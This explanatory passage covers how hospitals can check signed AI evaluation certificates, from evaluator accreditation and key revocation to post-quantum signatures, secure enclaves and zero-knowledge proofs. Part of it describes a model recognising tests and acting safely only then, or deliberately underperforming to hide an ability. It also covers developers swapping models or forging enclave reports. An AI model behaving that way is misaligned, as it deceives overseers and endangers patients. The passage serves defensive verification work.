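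A signature can't remove these pressures, but the record can show some of them. Calder could add fields for who paid the evaluator, who chose it and how many days of access it had. A hospital is probably best served by a certificate from an evaluator that the developer didn't select. The developer can also sign the envelope, so that it can't later deny supplying that version of the model.

### Who accredits the evaluators

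If hospitals rely on evaluators, somebody has to decide which firms qualify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if audits became common.

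The question became more urgent on 29 September 2026, when the White House released an accord in which large AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai is right about the gap, but heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation.

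*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) offers the most direct answer to the problem of developers choosing their own auditors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits. If the developer of Heron-2 couldn't choose Calder, Calder would have much less to gain from a generous score. But the fees would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out.

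The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior. The same could happen with certificates if an accreditor approved firms for a test that had little bearing on safety and buyers took the approval as a general endorsement.

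An accreditor could also run the shared root or the approved list of evaluators, so that hospitals could check a firm's accreditation automatically.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A platform's independence can change after verifiers have decided to trust it. Hugging Face issues the tokens behind the "verified" badges on its leaderboards. On 3 September, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced that the chip maker had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected the sale to close in the first half of 2027, so the Tribune's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.93 billion* is premature in stating that Nvidia "has acquired" it. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution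 point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

If the sale goes through, the issuer of the badges will belong to Nvidia, which has a stake in many of the results. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on the platform and has backed Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with others there. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, earlier turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

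Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. This commitment to access is useful, and there is no evidence that Nvidia intends to interfere with scores. An independent issuer would need further safeguards, such as outside control of the token key, a public log of every token, and a rule that someone else verifies Nvidia's own models.

A hospital could not tell from a token or signature that an issuer had been sold, because the same key would produce the same kind of result before and after the sale. The hospital's trust store should therefore record who owns each issuer, and a staff member should review the entry whenever the owner changes.

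## Replacing and revoking keys while old certificates stay in use

Calder will replace its signing key several times while hospitals still rely on certificates signed with earlier keys. A planned change mostly takes good timing, but if someone steals the key, hospitals have to work out which old certificates they can still trust.

### A planned replacement

Suppose Calder wants to stop signing with the key `calder-2027-a` at the end of 2027.

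1. In September 2027 it generates the next key, `calder-2028-a`, and signs a public-key certificate for it with its root key, which hospitals already trust.
2. Until 31 December it goes on signing with the old key while hospitals load the new one.
3. On 1 January 2028 it starts signing with the new key and destroys the old private key.
4. Hospitals keep the old public key until 31 December 2028, when the last certificate signed with it expires.

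The old key therefore has one period for signing and a longer one for checking. The hospital's store entry had only a single pair of dates, so its program would accept a record dated June 2028 under the old key. The entry needs three dates:

```
"sign_from": "2027-01-01",
"sign_until": "2027-12-31",
"check_until": "2028-12-31"
```

The program compares the date in the record with the first two and today's date with the third.

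The internet's domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, went through a similar change in 2026. Its signed answers depend on one root key, managed by the non-profit ICANN. ICANN (2026) announced that the new key would begin signing on 11 October, 21 months after it was first published, and that the old one would retire in January 2027. Three months between those steps is enough because the signatures last only weeks and ICANN keeps renewing them, whereas Calder's last certificates run for a year.

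Many of the programs that check these answers learn the new key automatically. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that they accept it once they have seen it, signed by the current key, for a set period. The wait gives the real owner time to notice and object if someone who has stolen the current key uses it to announce a new one.

Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, report that the first replacement was delayed from October 2017 to October 2018 because signals from some of these programs suggested that they didn't have the new key. After the 2026 switch, ICANN was again looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Calder should send every hospital a test record signed with the new key and wait for replies before switching. It should also check the age of its hardware module. Wessels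 and Arends report that ICANN had to retire a key generated in 2023 without using it, because the modules holding it had reached the end of their support.

### Why the date in the record doesn't help after a theft

A thief with Calder's key can write any date into a record. A certificate forged in October can carry a run date in March, and its signature will still be valid. To tell genuine certificates from forged ones, the hospital needs a date from somebody who doesn't hold Calder's key.

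RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get one:

1. Calder signs the record and computes a digest of the signature.
2. It sends the digest to a timestamping service run by another organisation. The service never sees the certificate.
3. The service adds the current time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
4. Calder sends the token out with the certificate.
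5. The hospital hashes the signature, compares the result with the digest in the token, and checks the token with the service's public key from its own trust store.

A timestamp token proves that a signature existed by a certain time. Someone who steals the signing key can also get a token, but only one dated after the theft.

The digest has to cover the signature. If it covered only the record, a dishonest developer could get a false record timestamped in August, then buy the stolen key and sign the record in September. The timestamp would predate the theft even though the signature was made after it.

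An entry in a public append-only log can serve the same purpose. The log's operator regularly publishes a signed digest of the whole log, computed with a hash tree. Anyone who kept an earlier digest can check that the longer log still begins with the same entries, so the operator can't insert a backdated entry unnoticed. A timestamping service offers no such check, so anyone who steals its key can backdate tokens.

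### Sorting 240 certificates

By 20 October 2027 Calder has signed 240 certificates with `calder-2027-a`. That day it discovers that an intruder copied the key on 1 September.

| Independent timestamp | Certificates | What hospitals should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 September | 180 | Keep accepting them |
| From 1 September onwards | 35 | Refuse them until Calder reissues them |
| None | 25 | Refuse them until Calder reissues them |

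The first 180 signatures existed when only Calder had the key, so they remain valid. The other 60 certificates need to be reissued. The thief could have obtained the timestamps on the next 35 as easily as Calder could, and the last 25 could date from any day, regardless of the dates in their records.

Most of the 60 are probably genuine. Calder can compare them with its own files, sign the genuine ones again with a new key and have them stamped. It doesn't need to repeat the tests, as long as the intruder couldn't alter those files.

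The hospital's store entry had a `revoked` field that was either true or false. Setting it to true would reject all 240 certificates, including the 180 good ones. A date works better:

```
"compromised_from": "2027-09-01"
```

The program then rejects any certificate signed with this key unless it has a valid independent timestamp from before that date. Revocation lists for X.509 certificates have an optional "invalidity date" field for the same purpose.

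Calder may not know exactly when the theft happened. Suppose Calder last confirmed that the key was safe on 1 July, and the first suspicious login was on 1 September. The cut-off should be 1 July. If 48 of the 180 timestamps fall between those dates, 132 certificates remain valid and 108 must be reissued. The earlier cut-off requires 48 extra signatures, but a cut-off after the theft could let a forged score through.

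Sometimes there is no date before which a key's signatures can be trusted. The Indian certification authority eMudhra created signing keys in April 2025 with a faulty script that cut each private number to a value below 256. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that one of the keys was the number four. An outsider noticed the fault in October 2026. eMudhra found no sign of misuse, but The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* notes that nobody can rule out misuse over such a long period. Timestamps couldn't show that signatures made with those keys were genuine, because anyone could have worked out the private numbers from the first day.

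An issuer might also lie about a leak. If Calder regretted a certificate from May, it could claim that somebody stole the key in April. It would then have to reissue every genuine certificate stamped since April. The hospital should be suspicious if Calder reissued all of them except the one from May.

### Spreading the news

Hospitals can apply the cut-off only once they learn of it. They can learn of it from a revocation list, a signed file of keys that verifiers must no longer accept, or must accept only with a timestamp from before the cut-off. If a hospital downloads the list daily, it can work offline between downloads but may learn of a theft a day late. The list's publisher must sign it with a different key from the stolen one, or the thief could publish a newer list that omits the stolen key.

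With online queries, the hospital asks a server whether Calder's key has been revoked each time it checks a certificate, and the server returns a signed answer. This information is more current, but the check needs a network connection, and the server's owner learns which issuers the hospital deals with. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, closed its query service in 2025, partly because of this privacy problem.

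Short-lived key certificates can remove the need for revocation messages. Northgate, the authority that vouches for evaluators, could certify Calder's key for only a week at a time and stop renewing after a theft. This limits the damage only after someone discovers the theft. In the example, the theft went unnoticed for 49 days, and Northgate would have renewed the stolen key's certificate every week. Shortening the life of the evaluation certificates wouldn't help either, because the thief can write a new expiry date. Old evaluation certificates would also need timestamps to show that Calder signed them during a week when Northgate vouched for the key.

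The fastest method in the eMudhra case was a list that the software maker sent out. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* credits its two revocation systems with protecting Firefox users within three hours of disclosure. Other programs were slower. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Apple blocked the certificates in Safari in October, but that the command-line tools curl and git on Apple computers kept trusting them until a system update. A hospital with several checking programs has to make sure that each one receives the revocation.

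A program that asks whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer. Browsers have usually accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a broken server could block access to thousands of websites. But an attacker who can present a forged certificate to a user can often block the query too, so that the browser accepts the forgery.

If the revocation server is unavailable while a hospital is buying a model, the program can use its saved revocation list if that is still in date. Otherwise it should return a separate result such as `REVOCATION_UNKNOWN`, which doesn't count as acceptance, and try again later, since the purchase can wait. A server fault is a poor reason to switch off a model already in use, so the hospital can keep relying on the last successful check for a few days, with a fixed deadline and a named person who has to act on it.

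### Removing an issuer from trust stores

Revoking individual certificates works only if the issuer knows what it signed. DigiNotar, the Dutch authority that an intruder broke into in 2011, did not know. It noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not inform the public. It missed a certificate for Google's websites, and somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. At the end of August, a user there reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser.

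The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 false certificates, but the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records, so nobody could be sure the count was complete. Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's root from their trust stores. Browsers then rejected all certificates that depended on that root, including genuine ones and any forgeries that had not been found. The Dutch government had to quickly replace the certificates on many of its websites, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

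Browser makers can now be more selective. When Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from the authority Entrust in 2024, it still accepted those whose public log entries were dated before a cut-off in November. This applied the rule for the 180 certificates to a large part of the web. In eMudhra's case, according to iTnews, Google and Mozilla chose to let older certificates run until they expired, while Microsoft decided to remove all ten of eMudhra's remaining roots.

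### Public logs and the people who watch them

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A log of evaluation certificates could work the same way. Each entry would contain a certificate's digest and key identifier, and the log would check the signature first, so that strangers couldn't fill it with false entries in Calder's name. Hospitals would refuse certificates without proof of an entry. A thief would then have to publish evidence of each forgery to use it. If Calder had signed 240 certificates and the log listed 241, Calder would know that somebody else had used its key.

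This works only if Calder checks the log. If it compares the log with its files every night, it can discover the theft a day after the first forgery. Without that comparison, the forged entry makes the certificate look more credible, because the hospital's program finds the proof it checks for.

The faulty eMudhra certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits before an outsider tested the keys, iTnews reports. Calder could pay another firm to watch the log too, which would also help if a Calder employee misused the key.

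### Withdrawing a result without revoking the key

A certificate can be wrong even when the key that signed it is secure. If Calder finds that version 2.4.0 of its test program marked some wrong answers as right, it should withdraw only the affected certificates. Revoking the key would invalidate good results from other versions and leave certificates with early timestamps valid even if their scores were wrong.

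Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes signed licences for using a particular AI system in a particular setting, and lists four grounds for suspending or revoking one:

- a serious incident has occurred;
- the evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete;
- the system has changed beyond its approved scope;
- a regulator has changed the required thresholds.

None of these concerns a stolen key, which would need a separate procedure because it affects many licences at once.

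Only the second ground means that the certificate was wrong when the issuer signed it. If Heron-2's developer changes the model, Calder's 81.2% score is still correct for the old version. A new threshold may change the hospital's decision but not the score. A withdrawal notice should therefore give a reason and a date, so that an auditor reviewing a purchase can tell whether the hospital relied on a false score or on a true one that later stopped being relevant.

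Saparning would publish revocations in public logs, so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status. Calder could do the same with a signed list of withdrawn certificates. The list should identify each certificate by the digest of its record, since a holder can sometimes produce a second valid signature on the same record.

### When the signature method weakens

Breaking the signature scheme mathematically has much the same effect as stealing the private key. Anyone who learns how to compute private keys from public ones can sign as Calder with any date they like. The old signatures still pass the check, but they no longer show who made them.

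Timestamps help here too, as long as the timestamp's own signature method survives. Calder can keep the evidence alive by stamping it again in time:

1. In 2027 Calder signs a certificate, and a service stamps it using RSA.
2. In 2030 RSA starts to look weak. Calder gets a new stamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the certificate, its signature and the old stamp.
3. In 2033 somebody breaks RSA and the method that Calder used.
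4. In 2035 an auditor checks the newer stamp. It shows that everything underneath existed in 2030, when nobody could yet have forged it.

A new stamp made in 2034 would be useless, because by then a forger could have made the old signature and the old stamp. Adding the new stamp early takes little work, because Calder can combine the digests of all 240 certificates in one hash tree and have only the final digest stamped. If the hash function is also weakening, Calder has to hash the original files again with a stronger one.

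RSA has weakened fairly gradually. Mozilla says the minimum acceptable key size rose from 512 bits to 1,024 in 2012 and 2,048 in 2014. Gradual weakening like this leaves time to get new stamps.

### The news of November and December 2026

Other weaknesses can appear suddenly. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum methods, which should withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

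Ed25519, the method in Calder's earlier examples, may be one of those affected. In its advisory, the NSA tells organisations to look for several kinds of signature, including Ed25519's family. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that curves of about 256 bits, including Ed25519's, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in its older guidance. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so Ed25519's absence from its recommendations doesn't mean it is insecure.

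We can't tell from the public wording who is right, but Calder doesn't need to know. It can make new signatures with little effort, and it could lose every certificate if it wrongly relied on Ed25519.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature method. A panel of 21 cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack becomes efficient as one measure of the lattice's size grows, but ML-DSA keeps that measure fixed at 256 and gets its strength in another way. Against ML-DSA's smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no computer could ever carry out. The panel still expects improvements to the attack. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine methods based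 on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly.

NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the agency's plan for replacing the older methods. Six weeks later NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. An executive order from June 2026 already requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by the end of 2031.

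### Choosing a method now

ML-DSA hides its private key, a list of small numbers, by multiplying it by a large public table and adding small errors. Recovering the key means solving a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, uses only hash functions. In a simplified version, Calder prepares to sign a single bit by picking two secret random numbers and publishing the digest of each. It reveals the first to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1, and anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published digest. Signing a 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one record, so SLH-DSA uses hash trees to place a very large number of sets under one short public key.

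| Method | Signature size | What a forger must break | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | A 256-bit curve | In doubt |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 4,627 bytes | Structured lattices | NIST confident; known attack impractical |
| SLH-DSA, highest level, compact version | 29,792 bytes | Hash functions | Unaffected by the lattice attack |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA together | 34,419 bytes | Both of the above | Strongest, if verifiers require both |

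SLH-DSA suits evaluation certificates well. Its signatures are large and slow to make, but Calder signs only a few hundred records a year. The certificates already depend on hash functions for the digests of the model and the test, and if those functions failed badly enough to break SLH-DSA, the digests would be useless too.

Specialists disagree about whether SLH-DSA should be paired with a second signature method. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Dreamseeker, 2026), a mailing-list message from January, quotes Simon Josefsson, a co-author of the Ed25519 specification, who favoured pairing SLH-DSA with Ed25519 for software that has to last. Clemens Lang of Red Hat doubted that SLH-DSA needed a second method, and pointed out that the NSA's rules for government systems allow ML-DSA but not SLH-DSA. The exchange came before the December news, which makes Ed25519 a weaker choice for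 the second method. If a customer is bound by the NSA's rules, Calder has a good reason to add an ML-DSA signature.

Pairing a signature method with a second one makes more sense when the method is new. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. No production system depended on HAWK, but an issuer that had adopted it early, without a second method, would have had to reissue every certificate signed with it.

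A pair of signatures protects the hospital only if the hospital's program requires both. If either one is enough, a forger can delete the stronger signature and forge the weaker. Both this requirement and the choice of method have to come from the hospital's trust store, not from the certificate. Dreamseeker gives a similar warning about "cryptographic agility", the ability to change methods easily. Designers have often provided it by letting the sender choose the method.

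Valsorda notes that signatures become safe only once the verifier has no vulnerable trust anchors left. If the hospital adds Calder's new SLH-DSA key but keeps the Ed25519 key for old certificates, somebody who can break Ed25519 can forge an old certificate. The hospital could demand an independent timestamp from before the break, but nobody outside the two companies can date the break, because the companies have withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. Somebody else may also have found the weakness earlier.

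Calder can avoid the problem by signing every current certificate again with the new key. Hospitals can then delete the old key. An issuer that has closed can't sign again, so holders of its certificates should have them timestamped again now with a post-quantum method. A timestamp from December 2026 is probably good enough for a benchmark score. Mozilla assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used method, but expects them to aim at high-value targets.

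The hospital's software also has to handle the new formats correctly. In *From Public-Key Linting to Operational Post-Quantum X.509 Assurance*, Delgado (2026) found that an existing checking tool caught five out of ten deliberately faulty post-quantum certificates and rejected three valid ones. The hospital should therefore repeat all its test cases with the new method before it relies on the result, and add one in which somebody has removed half of a pair.

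## What a valid signature leaves unproved, and what enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs add

Suppose Calder's key is safe and the certificate for Heron-2 passes every check. The hospital then knows that Calder stated a score of 81.2%, but not whether Calder ran the test or whether the score is a good guide to the model the hospital will use.

### How a valid certificate can mislead

The developer may serve a different model from the one Calder tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a vendor that trains a model to be safer, reports its safety results, and then serves the version without that training because it performs better. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists cheaper substitutions, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or returning a stored answer to a similar question. If the hospital downloads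 Heron-2, it can detect a swap by checking the digest in the record, but if the developer hosts the model, no field in the record can reveal one.

The certificate may report the best of many runs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave one compressed model 500 multiple-choice questions on three computer set-ups and got scores of 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer could publish only the 52.6%, and more runs would give it more chances at a higher score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the model's average. Calder's `attempt` field shows repeated runs at Calder, but not runs done privately.

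The test questions may have been in the training data. Suppose Heron-2 had seen 300 of Calder's 1,000 questions with their answers and got all 300 right. Its total of 812 right answers would then include only 512 of the other 700 questions, or 73.1%, but Calder's record would look the same as if Heron-2 had seen none of them.

Only a record made during training could show this. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a system that records a fingerprint of the model before and after each update, along with digests of the data used. The system replays a random sample of updates to check them, and a verifier can later search the digests for a particular test question. In trials on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The search could miss a reworded question, though, because its digest would be different. The fast version also assumes that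 the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computers, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is dishonest.

The scoring may be faulty. When Schnabl and colleagues ran an evaluation in an enclave, the score was 51.4% if unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% if they were left out, so the scoring program failed to read about 52 of the 500 answers. If some of those answers contained the right letter in an unexpected form, both figures misstate the model's accuracy. Readers could see this risk if the record gave the marking rule and the number of unreadable answers, and an auditor with the logs could mark those answers again.

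The model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Volkswagen sold cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Heron-2 might likewise recognise an exam question and refuse to recommend a dangerous dose, then recommend it to a nurse in an ordinary chat. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. A signature cannot expose either behaviour, because every field in the record is still true. Calder can make its test look more like real requests, and the hospital can compare the test results with how the model behaves in use.

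Even a clean score may not measure what matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model scored below some limit on a risk test doesn't show that the limit addresses the real concern. For the hospital, a good score on exam questions may be weak evidence that Heron-2 summarises patients' notes well.

### How Attestable Audits uses a secure enclave

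Calder could also have made up the 812. Sokolov (2026) notes in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that a signature shows which key signed a record, but not what state the machine was in. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs tie the result to the computation that produced it.

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the owner's other software can't read or change. The hardware can sign a report that identifies the code inside. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, a test of Heron-2 would go like this:

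1. A cloud computer starts an enclave from a published program. The hardware measures the firmware and the program, which means that it stores digests of them in special registers.
2. The enclave generates an encryption key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the register values and the public key.
3. The developer and Calder each check the report and encrypt their files with that key. The developer sends the model, and Calder sends its questions and marking program. Neither sees the other's files.
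4. The enclave runs the test in a restricted area, so that the model and the marking program can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave computes digests of the model and the test. The hardware signs a second report linking them to the result, and the enclave publishes the report in a public log.

The hospital checks the second report's signature with the hardware vendor's public key. It then compares the register values with those of the approved program, the model digest with that of the model it is buying, and the test digest with the one Calder announced.

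An implementer could easily copy a mistake in the paper. The text says the second report covers the result, but in the pseudocode the hardware signs only the digests of the model and the test. Someone could then claim a score of 91.2% and attach a genuine report from a run that scored 81.2%. To prevent this, the hardware must also sign the result.

The design also covers hosted models. A second enclave loads the model, stops if its digest differs from the one in the audit report, and signs each answer together with the prompt and the model's digest. The hospital can therefore detect whether the model was swapped after the test, which it can't do with Calder's signature.

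The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for toxic replies.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
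| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that support GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The lower MMLU score also matters, because the report would certify the compressed model. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs the digests of both versions, but this doesn't show that the two versions behave alike.

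An earlier system, *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), used Intel enclaves to sign model card entries, including those on accuracy, fairness and training data. The largest model tested had fewer than 15 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in *Attestable Audits*.

Neither system fixes the other problems. An enclave will still sign a score from a faulty marking program or a model that memorised the questions. The developer could also run the enclave twenty times and block the network connection whenever the result was bad, so that only the best report reached the log.

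### What the verifier needs before it can trust an enclave

As with Calder's own key, the hospital needs to get the hardware maker's root key from an independent source.

The check also needs a list of approved code digests. Suppose the developer writes a program that always prints "912 right answers" and runs it in a genuine enclave. The hardware correctly signs the digest of that program, and the signature passes against the maker's real root. Only the list shows that this isn't Calder's test program. If the program is open source, an auditor can read it, build it and compute the digest independently.

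Duddu and colleagues put such a list in their verifier, along with the claims each enclave program may make. They also rely on a second outside party to vouch for the test data, since the hardware maker knows nothing about medical questions.

The developer could save a genuine report from a day when it was serving Heron-2 and show it again after switching models. To prevent this, the hospital sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the hardware includes it in the signed report. Sokolov found that Project Veraison, an open-source program for checking such reports, did not check the nonce in one of its methods and accepted a replayed report. A source-code review found the same omission in a second method. After a small fix to the first method, the program accepted a report in the session it was made for and rejected the same report in a later one.

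### Extracted signing keys and TEE Anchor

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys of some enclaves. A developer with such a key could sign a report of 912 right answers for a test that never ran, and the report would pass verification against the maker's root. This is a serious problem for evaluation certificates because the developer may own the server and have unlimited time with it.

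Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that a proper fix requires changes to the processors. In the meantime, Sakurai proposes a second endorsement from the organisation that owns the machine. Suppose a cloud company called Eastmere keeps its servers in a guarded building:

1. Eastmere reads each processor's unique identifier from data that the hardware maker has signed.
2. It issues a public-key certificate containing that identifier, signed under Eastmere's own root.
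3. The hospital checks an enclave's report as usual and takes the processor's identifier from the maker's signed data.
4. It checks Eastmere's certificate and accepts the report only if the two identifiers match.

If the developer extracts a key from a server in its own office, the maker's certificate ties that key to that server's identifier. Eastmere has never endorsed the server, so the hospital refuses the report. Eastmere can also revoke a machine's certificate when it sells the machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the maker.

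The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each works only with its maker's processors. Another approach uses a separate security chip, which takes hundreds of milliseconds to sign and has its own weaknesses.

The hospital now needs Eastmere's root key as well as the maker's, and it has to trust Eastmere's guards, staff and suppliers. The endorsement would be worthless if the developer owned the data centre and issued it to itself.

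### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers used in it. The verifier doesn't need special hardware or the model's weights.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a product is much quicker than computing it. Suppose the developer claims that

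| Table A | | × | Table B | | = | Table C | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 5 | 6 | | 19 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | | 7 | 8 | | 43 | 50 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3.

- From B it gets 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 31.
- From A and those results it gets 1 × 23 + 2 × 31 = 85 and 3 × 23 + 4 × 31 = 193.
- From C it gets 19 × 1 + 22 × 3 = 85 and 43 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 193, which match.

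If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 196. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes 125 billion.

Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digest that fixes the weights without revealing them. A hash of the commitment and the other data then supplies the random numbers, so the developer can't pick numbers that hide an error.

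South and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. Their software turns a model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic conditions that a correct run must satisfy. A setup step produces a proving key for the developer and a verification key for everyone else. For each test question, the developer proves that a model whose weights have a given digest produced a given answer. Anyone can count the right answers, or the developer can prove the total and keep the individual answers private. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced an answer the user received.

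Random challenges can deter cheating with modest effort. If the developer used another model for 5% of its answers and the hospital challenged 100 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A proof produced later shows only that the developer can produce the answer with the certified weights, not that it used them at the time.

### What proofs cost in 2024 and 2026

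The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters. Each proof covered one token (a word or part of a word), took 2,781 seconds to generate and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Generating proofs for a test with 1,000 one-letter answers would have taken 32 days on one machine. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

Proofs now take far less computation than they did then. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. That same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for models with public weights. The table also includes three slower systems. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the DeepProve figure from *Bits Under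 ZK-LLM* (2026), and the VerInf figure from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve, without a GPU | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
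| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds of GPU time |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, proofs for Calder's 1,000 questions would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, even if every question filled the 1,024-token limit. The developer would also need a one-time 39 minutes to prepare the model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving uses roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A developer might not accept that overhead for every customer's request, but could easily accept it for a test.

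FlashProve doesn't cover random word choice and by default checks only one token per request. A test with one-letter answers at temperature 0 fits both limits. Sable can prove whole replies of several thousand tokens, but its proofs leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model, so Sable is unsuitable for a developer that keeps its weights secret.

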